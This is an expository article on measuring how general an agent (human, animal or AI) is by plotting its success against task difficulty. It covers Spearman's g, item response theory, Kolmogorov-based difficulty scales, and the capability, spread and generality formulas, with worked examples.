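# Measuring the generality of an agent from its success across task difficulty

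## Why average scores and the general factor do not show how general an agent is

Generality is the extent to which an agent can handle all sorts of tasks. The agent may be a person, an animal, a group or a machine. Psychologists have studied general intelligence in humans since the early twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build it since the 1950s. For most of that time, neither field could measure how general a particular agent was. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, plot an agent's success against task difficulty and take two measures from the curve: capability, the level of difficulty the agent reaches, and generality, how completely it succeeds on tasks up to that level.

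An agent's average score does not show how general the agent is. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, writes the average as a weighted sum, in which the agent's result on each task is multiplied by that task's weight. The evaluator has to choose the weights and put the results in a common unit, because otherwise a game scored out of 10,000 points will count for far more than a puzzle scored out of one. Even with the weights and unit settled, the same average of half marks can come from an agent that solved half the problems of every kind or from one that solved all the problems of some kinds and none of the others.

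### Spearman's correlations and the general factor

Psychologists have a more refined measure than the average score, called the general factor. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman ranked boys at an English preparatory school in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones. For each pair of subjects he calculated the correlation, which is 0 when a boy's rank in one doesn't help predict his rank in the other, and 1 when the two rankings match exactly. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and tone discrimination to 0.83 between classics and French. Spearman inferred that all these activities draw on some common function or group of functions.

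The positive pattern has held up ever since, though Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, note that it is weaker among people of high ability. Psychologists summarise it with the general factor, or g, a single statistical factor that usually explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance between people across mental tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. To find g, a researcher looks for one hidden variable that would account for the correlations between the tests. When all the correlations are positive, such a factor must exist mathematically. Kovacs and Conway therefore describe g, in the statistical sense, as a more sophisticated way of restating that the tests correlate.

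Researchers disagree about what causes the correlations. Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of g, regarded it as a source of the differences in performance. Kovacs and Conway suspect instead that many tests draw on the same processes of attention and control, so a weakness in those processes lowers scores on all of them, with no general ability involved. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, explore a third possibility, that memory, language and spatial skill strengthen one another as a child develops. On that view, g is an index like the Dow Jones, which summarizes the economy but does not make it grow.

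The question of generality does not depend on this dispute, because g is derived from differences between people whichever side is right. Borsboom and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, quote Jensen himself as saying that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1". If all the boys in a school got the same marks as each other, there would be no correlations to compute and so no g, however versatile each boy was.

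An individual's score on g gives their standing relative to others. A high score means better results across the battery than most people get, but it does not measure how even those results are. Spearman mentions in a footnote that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually". He replies that a correlation is only a measured tendency, which leaves room for exceptions and allows an estimate of how common they are. This is a good defence of the correlation, but it also means that a strong g in the school is no evidence of how general that one boy was.

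There are further reasons not to assume that a group's structure holds for each of its members. Borsboom and colleagues report a simulation in which each artificial person had a different mental structure, some with one underlying factor and others with up to four. A single factor still fitted the differences between these people. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports on 101 adults aged 20 to 31 who each did nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about 100 days. The researchers measured how evenly the nine tasks were related to the leading factor, using an index with a maximum of 3. The index was 2.93 for differences between people but averaged 1.06 for one person's changes from day to day, after the researchers removed slow trends such as the effect of practice. The study shows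 that a pattern can be strong across people and weak within individuals. It does not measure generality in the sense that matters here, because it concerns changes over time, and a person with very uneven abilities could still have good and bad days on all nine tasks at once.

The dependence on a population is a bigger problem for machines than for humans. Humans form a natural group to sample from, but computer programs do not, and anyone can copy a program as often as they like. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues point out that adding enough copies of an unusual specialist, good only at one small group of hard problems, makes the other agents in the analysis the unusual ones, even though they have not changed.

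### Item response theory, and the curve turned round

Averages and g both leave out how hard each question is. Item response theory puts difficulty in. It is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items (the single questions or tasks) together, from one table of right and wrong answers. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, set out the standard version, in which the probability of a right answer is

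P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, and the other three letters describe the item. Difficulty, b, sets where on the ability scale the probability of success rises, and discrimination, a, sets how steeply it rises. Guessing, c, is the probability that an agent with no ability gets the item right. For a fixed item, the formula gives an S-shaped curve that rises with ability, called the item characteristic curve. For example, if an item has a difficulty of 3, a discrimination of 2 and a guessing rate of 0.1, an agent of ability 2 solves it with probability 0.21, one of ability 3 with probability 0.55, and one of ability 4 with probability 0.89.

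The agents' abilities and the items' difficulties are both unknown at first. The usual procedure starts with a rough value for each agent's ability, such as its number of right answers, fits the items to those values, re-estimates the abilities from the fitted items, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. So an item counts as hard because few agents solve it, and an agent counts as able because it solves items that few others do. Both estimates are population-dependent, so the values for one agent can change when other agents are added or removed.

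The method also cannot use items on which all agents do equally well or equally badly. When Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted the model to published AI results on 49 Atari video games, counting human-level play as success, they had to discard eight games. On seven of them no technique reached human level, and on the eighth, *Krull*, every technique did. Designers of human tests do much the same on purpose, since a question that everybody answers correctly cannot separate one person from another. But discarding easy questions is a drawback when studying generality, because a specialist might be identifiable by its failures on them.

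Still, the theory contains a second curve, which is the one that matters for generality. The formula depends on ability and difficulty only through their difference, so they lie on the same scale and their roles can be swapped. When the agent is fixed and the difficulty of the items varies, the curve normally falls from left to right, because the agent does worse on harder items. Psychologists call this the person characteristic curve. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who apply it to machines, call it the agent characteristic curve.

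In the standard model, the agent affects that curve only through its ability, a single number that shifts the whole curve left or right. The items determine the curve's shape. In the simplest version of the theory, where all items have the same slope and guessing plays no part, an agent's estimated ability depends only on how many items it answers correctly, so two agents with the same total get the same curve, whichever items they solved.

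One can also draw the curve without a model by sorting the items by difficulty, calculating the agent's average success at each level, and joining the points. The curve may be flat or jagged, or rise where one would expect it to fall, and any of these shapes is information about the agent. If the difficulties are not based on the agents' results, one agent's curve does not depend on the other agents.

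### Tests meant for any agent

That last condition connects the curve to universal psychometrics, a research programme that aims to develop tests suitable for any human, animal, machine or group. Unlike ordinary psychometrics, which was developed for people, these tests cannot assume that subjects can read a question, are willing to answer it, and come from a population large enough for statistical analysis.

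The work that led to the generality measure began in the late 1990s with Hernández-Orallo's C-test, in which the test taker has to continue a series of letters. Psychologists had used letter series since the 1930s, but the C-test derived the difficulty of each series from its computational complexity, which is roughly how long a program it takes to produce the series and how long that program has to run. The difficulty of each item is therefore known before anyone takes the test. In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which replaced written questions with small interactive worlds that give out rewards and become more or less complex depending on how the agent is doing. The examiner can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. In 2014, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda set out universal psychometrics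 as a research programme, and Hernández-Orallo (2017) covered it at book length in *The Measure of All Minds*.

Dissatisfaction with how AI is evaluated was part of the motive. Most AI evaluation is task-oriented, meaning that it checks whether a system performs a specified job. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo accepts this for systems with one job, but adds that such a test may really measure what the engineers can do. One could fairly say that the team behind Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer, defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Evaluating a system that is supposed to be general requires measuring what the system can do, including on problems it has never met.

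### Two agents with the same average

A small worked example in the 2021 paper shows the problems with the older measures. Two agents take six tasks of four items each, and each item is marked right or wrong. Both agents get 15 of the 24 items right, an average of 0.625.

Agent 1 scores 0.75 on three of the tasks and 0.5 on the other three. Agent 2 scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on one, and 0 on the remaining two. One way to compare their generality is to compute the variance of each agent's scores, which is the average squared distance from the agent's own mean. It is 0.016 for Agent 1 and 0.203 for Agent 2. Agent 1's lower variance and its partial success on every task make it look more general.

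Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also group the same 24 items by subject matter into four domains, A to D. Agent 1 fails every item in D, which the grouping by task hid by spreading those failures across tasks. If each task contains exactly one item from each domain, Agent 1 scores zero in D and has all 15 of its successes in the other three domains, while Agent 2 succeeds on four of the six items in three domains and three of the six in the fourth. Agent 1 therefore has the higher variance across domains, although it had the lower variance across tasks.

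| How one groups the 24 items | Variance, Agent 1 | Variance, Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Six tasks of four items | 0.016 | 0.203 |
| Four domains of six items (supposing one item per domain in each task) | at least 0.130 | 0.005 |
| No grouping, each item on its own | 0.234 | 0.234 |

The bottom row has to be a tie because, when every result is 0 or 1, the variance equals the average times one minus the average, so it adds no information beyond the average. Only the grouping breaks the tie, and whoever runs the test chooses the grouping. In a real study, perhaps nobody knows the right domains or suspects that D exists.

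Hernández-Orallo and colleagues find other problems with the variance. It treats 0.75 on one task as the same achievement as 0.75 on another, which is rarely true. It also assumes that the tasks are about equally difficult, but the example mixes easy, medium and hard ones. When the items are ordered by difficulty, the two agents look quite different. Agent 2 is reliable on the easy items, and its success drops sharply as they get harder. Agent 1's results are uneven throughout, and it fails the items in D at every difficulty.

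Agent 2 is therefore the more general of the two, even though it fails two tasks outright. Any real agent has a limited brain, or limited memory and computing time, so it will fail problems that demand more than it has. Those failures count against its capability rather than its generality. But an agent that fails an easy item while solving much harder ones elsewhere is probably specialised. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer an evolutionary parallel: a species that manages two undemanding situations is more likely to thrive than one that manages only a single demanding situation, provided that all three are equally common and equally rewarding. Where one hard task is far more rewarding than the rest, a specialist may do very well without being general.

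Under the proposed definition, an agent is fully general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty. The definition sets a limit because nobody should expect an agent to be good at all possible problems. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that, under certain assumptions about how problems are distributed, no method beats any other on average over all of them. But an agent with finite resources could succeed at every task below a certain difficulty.

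Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo illustrate generality with a pocket calculator. An ordinary calculator multiplies any two numbers short enough for it and fails on all larger ones, yet people still regard it as a general device for multiplication. They would not say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers, even if it had room for many more digits. Two ordinary calculators, one with eight digits and one with twelve, are equally general but differ in capability, and the larger one can multiply everything the smaller one can.

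All of this assumes that longer numbers are harder to multiply and that odd numbers are no harder than even ones. If every multiplication involving an odd number were rated harder than every multiplication of even numbers, the even-number calculator would appear perfectly general.

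## Choosing the tasks and the difficulty scale

As the even-number calculator shows, a claim about generality is only as sound as the difficulty scale it relies on. Before testing, the evaluator has to decide what range of difficulty the items will cover, where their difficulty values will come from, and how far apart to space them on the scale.

### From trivial items to impossible ones

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend a difficulty range that runs from items every agent solves to items no agent solves. The curve shows each agent's full decline, and any failures on easy items, only if the range is this wide.

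Most tests leave out the easiest and hardest tasks. Designers of human tests drop the items that everybody or nobody solves. Researchers who test animals also use a narrow range of difficulty, because otherwise all the animals might succeed or all might fail. Hernández-Orallo (2018) observes in *I.G* that designers of AI tests pick items that are neither too easy nor too hard for the best systems of the day, and replace them as the systems improve. Results from different years are then no longer on the same scale.

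A test without enough hard tasks understates an agent's capability and overstates its generality. Suppose an agent solves everything up to difficulty 4, and then its success falls steadily to zero at difficulty 12. Its capability, the area under the curve, is 8. If the hardest item on the test has a difficulty of 6, the measured area is only 5.75. The calculation also treats success as zero beyond that item, so an agent whose success declines gradually seems to succeed at nearly everything and then fail abruptly. An agent that solved every item on such a test would be measured as perfectly general.

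Leaving out the easiest tasks doesn't change an agent's measured generality if it would have solved them all, and lowers its measured capability only by the length of the difficulty range left out. But if the agent would have failed some of those tasks, leaving them out removes the failures that would have shown it to be a specialist. The published human results on the C-test, the letter-series test described earlier, cover difficulties 7 to 14. To calculate the average person's capability, Hernández-Orallo assumes complete success below 7 and complete failure above 14. The result is 9.86, of which 7 units come from the assumed success below 7. That assumption is safe for adults solving very short series, but it would not be safe for a program that knows only one kind of pattern.

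Guessing is also a problem for hard items. When an item offers two choices, an agent that guesses will be right half the time, however hard the item is. Its curve never reaches zero, and the area under it grows with every harder item the evaluator adds. *I.G* describes two remedies. The evaluator can fix a maximum difficulty, or can count an item as solved only if the agent's expected success rate on it reaches a threshold, such as 70 per cent. Using a threshold requires repeated attempts at each item or another way to estimate that rate.

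Tasks with a running score also need a pass mark, because their difficulty is undefined without one. Hernández-Orallo (2015) points out in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that the difficulty of the video game *Pac-Man* depends on how many points the player has to collect.

The items at each level should also differ in kind, or a specialist could pass for a generalist because the test covered only its speciality. *I.G* describes a way to ensure variety in computer-generated items. The generator picks a difficulty, picks at random among all the solutions of that difficulty, and then builds a task that the chosen solution solves.

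### Difficulty from the item itself

Intrinsic difficulty is based on an item's features or the resources needed to solve it, so it is the same for every test-taker, as in the C-test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give one agent and five items as the rough minimum for this kind of analysis.

The most ambitious intrinsic scale is Levin's Kt, which comes from the theory of computation. It builds on Kolmogorov complexity, which Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, define as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No procedure can calculate that length for every string, partly because a short program may run for an unlimited time before it outputs anything. Kt puts a price on running time:

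Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that output x, of length(p) + log₂ time(p)

Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length because the sum reflects how long it takes to find the program by search. One way to find a program that outputs x is to run all possible programs side by side, halving a program's share of the computer's time for each extra bit of length. A program of length L that needs T steps then finishes after roughly 2ᴸ × T steps of the whole search, the logarithm of which is L + log₂ T. As *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, Kt is therefore the logarithm of the search time, excluding the time for checking the answer, so each extra unit of Kt doubles the search time.

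A toy programming language illustrates the sum for the series a, d, g, j. The language has four instructions: write the current letter, move one letter forward, move one letter back, and return to the start of the program. Each instruction takes two bits. The current letter is initially a, and returning to the start does not reset it. The program "write, forward, forward, forward, return" produces the series with five instructions, or 10 bits. It writes the four letters in 16 steps, three rounds of five plus a final write, and log₂ 16 is 4. No program in this language gives a lower sum, so the Kt of the series is 14. For the series a, a, a, a, the program "write, return" takes 4 bits and 7 steps, for a Kt of 6.8.

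The C-test has its own language and so its own difficulty values. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), the series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12 because it interleaves two patterns, one moving back by one letter and the other moving forward by two, so the next letter is g. In early experiments, people did worse on series with higher values. This is good evidence for the scale, because the values were calculated without using human results. The approach also suits current AI. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), a language model is given a sequence and must write the shortest program that produces it, and researchers can generate practically unlimited sequences of varying difficulty.

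Kt can be misleading because it depends on the language. Suppose the toy language gains a fifth instruction, "move three letters forward", so that each instruction now needs three bits. The Kt of a, d, g, j falls from 14 to 12.3, while that of a, a, a, a rises from 6.8 to 8.8. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues cite a theorem that limits this dependence for program length. The shortest programs for the same string on any two universal machines differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. This constant hardly matters for a long string, but for a series of seven letters it could be larger than the item's entire difficulty.

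In a letter series, the program that generates the item is also the solution, but a very complicated maze or game may have a very simple solution. Hernández-Orallo therefore argues in the 2014 note that difficulty should be calculated from the complexity of the solution. This is harder to do because somebody has to find the solution first.

For this reason, researchers usually turn to simpler scales. In Elithorn's Perceptual Mazes, the test taker has to find a route through a lattice, collecting as many yellow dots as possible. The difficulty depends on the size of the maze, the density of the dots and the number of steps, all of which are easy to measure and vary. But researchers have to decide how much weight to give each feature, and they can't tell from the features which shortcuts will work. For example, a person who always heads for the nearest dot may solve a large maze but fail a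 small one.

Image distortion has the advantage of being a physical quantity. In an experiment by Rajalingham and colleagues, people, macaques and artificial neural networks saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second and then chose between two clear pictures. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived the difficulty of each item from four attributes of the distortion. The same scale applies to all three kinds of agent, but it doesn't account for how alike the two choices are. For example, a zebra is easier to pick out when the other choice is a teapot than when it is a horse.

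In the odour span task, a rat has to tell a new smell from those it has already met. Difficulty is the number of smells to remember, up to 72 in one experiment. This scale has a natural zero and unit, and it concerns memory regardless of how the rat's brain stores the smells. It also assumes that memory load is what makes the task hard. April and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected that the task may not measure the same processes as human working memory. If load matters little, a rat's success will be almost unrelated to the number of smells, and the rat will get a low generality value even if it has no speciality.

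This problem also arises with agents other than rats. A low generality value can mean either that the agent is specialised or that the difficulty scale does not capture what makes the items hard, and one agent's curve is not enough to tell which. If most agents in a varied group get low values, the scale is more likely to be the cause.

Ready-made hardness measures exist for data that a program has to sort into classes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try two of them on a classic set of 150 iris flowers from three species, each described by four measurements of its petals and sepals. The first measure is the proportion of a flower's ten most similar flowers that belong to another species. The second uses a decision tree, which sorts flowers by a chain of yes-or-no conditions, and counts how many conditions a flower passes through before the tree classifies it. Both measures can be computed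 automatically for almost any labelled data, but each resembles a particular way of solving the problem. A classifier that copies the majority among the ten nearest flowers will succeed where few of them belong to another species and fail where most do, so it will look general on the first measure almost by construction. The classifier that ranks as most general also differs between the two measures.

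An item may be hard for one method and easy for another. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* uses a test that researchers have given to dolphins and sea lions, in which the animal chooses between two panels according to the number of dots. All panels are about equally easy for an agent that counts the dots, but nearly equal panels are much harder to tell apart for an agent that samples random points to estimate how much of each panel the dots cover. Similarly, 13528/13528 might take more steps than 1252/626 by the general division method, but it looks easy to anyone who knows that a number divided by itself is 1.

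Hernández-Orallo addresses this problem by defining an item's difficulty relative to the whole task. One finds the simplest method that meets a lenient pass mark, then repeats the search as the pass mark rises step by step. An item's difficulty is the complexity of the first method in this sequence that handles it. In the dots test, "always choose the left panel" is the simplest method as long as half marks are enough, and stricter pass marks require methods that look at the dots. He offers the definition as a starting point, and it gives some items no difficulty value. Another drawback is that unusual items count as hard because only an elaborate method covers them, so an agent that neglects an unusual group of items loses little of its apparent generality.

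### Difficulty from other agents' results

When no intrinsic scale is available, evaluators can derive difficulty from how well other agents perform on the tasks. The table lists the options that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe, with their rules of thumb for the smallest workable data set.

| Source of difficulty | Value given to an item | Fewest agents | Fewest items |
|---|---|---|---|
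| Opponents' results | The opponent's average result | 5 | The opponents are the items |
| A reference agent | Share of agents that do worse than the reference agent | 20 | 20 |
| Ranks | The rank an agent has to reach | 20 | 5 |
| A reference distribution | The position an agent has to reach in a fixed set of results | 1 | 5 |
| Item response theory | The difficulty that the model estimates | Far more than 200 | 20 |

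In a chess tournament, each opponent serves as an item, and a strong opponent is a hard item. Using each opponent's final score to measure its difficulty needs no extra data, but it is flawed in small tournaments because that score includes the game against the agent under study. When the agent beats an opponent, it makes that opponent count as slightly easier.

Comparing scores with those of a reference agent turns them into successes and failures. On a set of Atari games, for example, an AI system succeeds at a game if it scores at least as well as a human player, and the game is hard if most systems score lower. Difficulty therefore depends on the choice of reference, since most games would look hard against an expert player and easy against a beginner.

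Ranks avoid that choice by splitting each game into several items, such as doing better than the bottom quarter of agents, doing better than half of them, and reaching the top quarter. Points in different games then don't need a common unit. But the split also builds a falling curve into the data, because an agent that reaches the top quarter in a game has also passed the lower marks. With a single game, every agent's curve would be a perfect step. With many games, the steps fall in different places, so the curve can slope gently, but it cannot rise, even for an agent that does better on hard games than on easy ones.

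A reference distribution works the same way, except that the marks come from a fixed set of results, such as those of an earlier group, so the evaluator can apply it to a single new agent. Item response theory needs the most data, and few AI benchmarks have results from hundreds of systems. Its difficulty values also have no natural zero, so someone has to decide where the scale starts before calculating an area from zero.

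The circularity described earlier for item response theory affects all these methods except the fixed distribution, and it can change which agents look general. Suppose nine ordinary agents solve item X and fail item Y, while a tenth, odd agent fails X and solves Y. If difficulty is the share of agents that fail, X has a difficulty of 0.1 and Y of 0.9. The ordinary agents solve the easy item and fail the hard one, as a general agent should, and the odd agent does the reverse. After adding 90 copies of the odd agent, 91 of the 100 agents fail X and 9 fail Y, so X has a difficulty of 0.91 and Y of 0.09. The odd agent now looks general and the nine ordinary agents look like specialists, although no agent has changed its answers.

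This is unlikely to happen by accident with animals or people, but it could easily happen with AI systems, since many of the systems on a benchmark may be versions of the same model. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest calculating difficulties from one population and then applying them to a new agent from outside it. The new agent then can't influence its own scale, but the scale still depends on which agents were in the original population.

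Other agents' results also cannot measure difficulty at either end of the range. Every item that all agents solve gets the same lowest difficulty, and every item that none of them solve gets the same highest difficulty, however much the items in each group differ. Item response theory cannot assign a difficulty to either kind of item, which is why the eight Atari games were discarded.

### Distances between difficulties

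Ranking tasks by difficulty is enough to check whether an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that perfect pattern. For every other agent, the distances between difficulties matter, because capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. *I.G* acknowledges that a new scale, such as a logarithmic one, changes this area even when it keeps all items in the same order.

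The comparison of two agents' generality can change with it. Suppose that one rat remembers up to 10 smells perfectly, is right half the time between 10 and 20, and always fails beyond that. Another is perfect up to 40, right half the time between 40 and 60, and always fails beyond. Counted in smells, the first rat's uncertain stretch is 10 wide and the other's is 20 wide, so the first is the more general. Counted in doublings, which is what a logarithmic scale does, the first rat's stretch is 1 wide and the other's is 0.58, so the verdict is reversed. (Real rats would be right half the time by guessing alone, which the example ignores.)

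The scale needs a constant unit, and statements such as "twice as capable" also require a true zero. The supplement to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* illustrates the point with thermometers. A two-metre object is twice as long as a one-metre object, but 100 degrees Fahrenheit is not twice as hot as 50. The number of smells has both properties as a count, but the fiftieth smell may not add as much difficulty as the fifth. There is a stronger case that Kt has a constant unit, because each step represents a doubling of search. The case is weakest for ranks and shares of agents, because the distance between the fifth and sixth of 20 systems depends on which systems took part.

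### One scale for different kinds of task

A test of general intelligence would have to combine mazes, letter series, games and many other tasks, and their difficulty values would need a common unit. If someone solves every maze up to difficulty 10 and every letter series up to difficulty 14, and none above, each success curve drops straight from 1 to 0. But when both tasks are plotted on the same axis, the person solves only the series between 10 and 14, and so looks partly specialised. That conclusion is correct only if a maze of difficulty 12 is as demanding as a letter series of difficulty 12, which neither scale guarantees.

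*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* suggests adjusting the pass marks of the tasks until they are equally difficult. Otherwise the easy task dominates the overall score. For example, if half the items in a test come from an easy task and half from a hard one, an agent that scores 0.8 on the easy half and 0.4 on the hard half averages 0.6, which is enough to pass if the pass mark is lenient. But to make the tasks equally difficult, we first need a measure of difficulty that applies to both.

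Hernández-Orallo proposes one in the same paper, the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps spent trying out and checking candidates. Kt is close to this, and in principle the measure covers any task a computer could carry out. But it requires choosing a reference machine, with the consequences already seen in the toy language, and fixing the number of attempts. Reciting a long text the agent has never seen is very hard with only one attempt, but easy if the agent sees the correct text after the first attempt and can copy it from memory. The measure also assumes a search that starts from nothing, while most agents start with some of the search already done. Many animals choose the larger of two amounts of food without any training, because their ancestors faced such choices countless times and the long search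 took place during their evolution.

According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, universal search in its plain form is also unusable in practice because its running time has enormous hidden factors. So for most real tasks, nobody can calculate the universal value, and evaluators have to use substitutes. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate the demands of each item, while other researchers use the time people need for a task.

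Some researchers define difficulty relative to the system as well as the task. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) define generalisation difficulty as how dissimilar a task is from the system's prior knowledge and experience. This makes sense for measuring how well a system learns, since solving a familiar problem shows little learning. It would be self-defeating as a scale for generality, because every subject that a specialist system had never encountered would count as hard for it, and its failures there would no longer count as failures on easy tasks.

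### Hard for people, easy for machines

An obvious objection to human-based scales is that people and machines find different things hard. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a program that takes IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that it exploited the fact that most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as inserting a missing number or completing a word. The program may need only the right template to answer a question that a person has to think about. A machine can also succeed at a task that people find hard and fail at an easier one. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a chess program that defeats a world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess.

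One reply is to define difficulty without using human results, as Kt does. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) also does this, and describes its test of increasing complexity for leading AI models as "human-agnostic". Both approaches still depend on a reference machine, so an agent whose built-in operations differ from that machine's will find some "hard" items easy.

*I.G* also lists methods that psychologists use to make tests fairer between groups: giving everyone an apparatus they have never seen, testing groups after they have adapted to the same culture, and building problems from new and abstract elements. These methods help when the groups differ in experience, but they help less against a program like Sanghi and Dowe's. Hernández-Orallo says the problem with IQ tests for computers is more that AI systems can easily specialise in them than that the tests are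 unfair.

A human scale can still be the right choice if the purpose is prediction, which Burden argues is a core purpose of evaluation. Users usually expect an AI system that can do something hard to be able to do easier things of the same sort, and they judge "easier" by their own standards. A low generality value on a human scale would therefore be a useful warning to anyone about to rely on Burden's imaginary chess program. The warning would be useful even if another scale, fitted to the way the program works, made its defeats by amateurs look like failures on hard positions.

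## Computing capability and generality from test results

Once every item has a difficulty, computing capability and generality takes only arithmetic. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start from a response matrix, a table with a row for each agent, a column for each item and a result between 0 and 1 in every cell. They process each row separately, so the calculation works even for a single agent.

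### From a row of results to two numbers

Suppose an agent takes ten items with difficulties between 0 and 5. It solves the four items below 2, fails one of difficulty 2.3, solves one of difficulty 2.6, and fails the four items above 3. The evaluator divides the difficulty scale into bins of width 1, each containing two items, and averages the results in each bin. The averages are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Plotting them against difficulty h gives the agent characteristic curve, ψ(h).

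Bin width is a compromise between limiting the effect of chance and showing how success declines with difficulty. In the odour span task, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grouped the number of smells a rat had to remember into seven bins of ten, from 2–11 to 62–71. Narrower bins would have held fewer trials, so chance would have affected each average more. But wide bins hide the decline. A single bin from 0 to 5 would give the agent above an average of 0.5 at every difficulty in that range.

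Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh

Each bin contributes its width times the agent's success rate there, so the agent's capability is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The success rate has no unit, so capability has the same unit as difficulty. Unlike the average score, capability counts every stretch of the scale equally, however many items it contains. If the easiest bin had eight items instead of two and the agent solved them all, its average score would rise from 0.5 to 0.69, but its capability would still be 2.5.

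To calculate generality, one needs a second quantity, the first moment of the curve:

M = ∫₀^∞ h · ψ(h) dh

M is the area Ψ with each piece multiplied by its difficulty, so success on hard items adds more to M than success on easy ones. With bins, one uses the difficulty at the middle of each bin, which gives M = 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 3.25. Dividing M by Ψ gives H, the average difficulty of the agent's successes, which is 1.3 here.

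An agent that solved everything up to 2.5 and nothing beyond would have the same capability, but its successes would have an average difficulty of 1.25, exactly half its capability. For such a perfect drop, 2H − Ψ is always zero, and for every other curve it is positive. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues multiply this difference by Ψ, so that the result doesn't depend on where along the scale the drop occurs, and take the square root to get back to units of difficulty. The result is the spread, and generality is its reciprocal:

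S = √((2H − Ψ) · Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 / S

For the agent above, S = √(6.5 − 6.25) = 0.5, and Γ = 2.

The formulas for Ψ and S work for a curve of any shape, as long as the area under it is finite. A simpler method would be to take the point where the curve falls fastest as capability and its steepness there as generality. That works for smooth curves, but real ones are often jagged. For example, repdiff, a program that took the letter-series test, looks for arithmetic progressions, and its curve zigzags too much for its slope to be sensibly compared with a human's. Hernández-Orallo has published R code for the calculation, with a short demonstration and the data from many of the experiments.

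### Three agents with the same capability

The table compares the agent above with two others on the same five bins. The names are only labels. The "coin-tosser" could equally be a specialist that solves every item in half the subjects and none in the rest.

| Agent | Success in the five bins | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
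| Inverted agent | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 9.25 | 3.5 | 0.29 |

All three agents have the same capability and, with equal numbers of items in each bin, the same average score. They differ only in how their successes are distributed across difficulty, and M reflects this difference. Few real agents are likely to resemble the inverted agent, but a difficulty scale that ranks the items badly could make an ordinary agent look inverted.

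*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) credits the 2021 paper with the relation between generality and spread, but it measures spread incorrectly, as how far the agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty. This formula gives the generalist and the inverted agent the same generality, 0.79, because their curves are mirror images. It also gives a perfect drop a spread above zero, and the agent appears less general the higher the difficulty it reaches.

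### Capability as a mean and spread as a standard deviation

The formula for spread looks less arbitrary when one reads it as a standard deviation. Take an agent whose curve starts at 1 and never rises on its way to 0. Imagine testing it many times, each time picking a subject at random and raising the difficulty until the agent starts to fail. Call the difficulty at which that happens X. The agent is still succeeding at difficulty h whenever X is greater than h, so

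P(X > h) = ψ(h)

Each difficulty h lies between 0 and X with probability ψ(h). Since X is the length of that interval, the mean of X is the integral of these probabilities over all difficulties, ∫ψ(h) dh, or Ψ. Similarly, X² is the integral of 2h from 0 to X, so the mean of X² is ∫2h · ψ(h) dh, or 2M. The variance of X is the mean of X² minus the square of the mean of X, or 2M − Ψ². Capability is therefore the mean of X, and spread is its standard deviation.

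The difficulty X at which the generalist starts to fail is 2 half the time and 3 the other half, so its mean is 2.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. If the coin-tosser is a specialist in half of the subjects, it reaches the end of the scale, 5, in those subjects and fails from the start in the others. The mean is again 2.5, but the standard deviation is 2.5. Its curve starts at 0.5 because X is zero in half of the subjects. The inverted agent has no X, because the chance of getting past a difficulty can't increase with the difficulty. Its spread of 3.5 is still a valid output of the formula, but no variable between 0 and 5 can have a standard deviation that large.

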